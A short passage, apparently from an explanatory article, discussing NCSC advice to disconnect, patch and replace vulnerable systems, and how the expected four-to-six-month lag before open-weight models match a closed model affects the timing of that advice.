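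The NCSC advises organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet, repair the rest within hours rather than days, and replace old systems they can't update or monitor. It also considers any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. This advice would be the same whether Mythos Preview had been one month ahead of trend or seven, because it depends on what models can do now and on attackers eventually having similar ones.

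The NCSC relies on a trend for the timing. It takes a lag of four to six months from AISI's work and expects open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027. With that lag, open-weight models comparable to a closed model released in November 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027. If the lag has grown to a year, as in the example of a jump, they would arrive in November 2027. The NCSC's wording covers both dates, but a company that planned its repairs around the later one would have no protection if the earlier one proved right.
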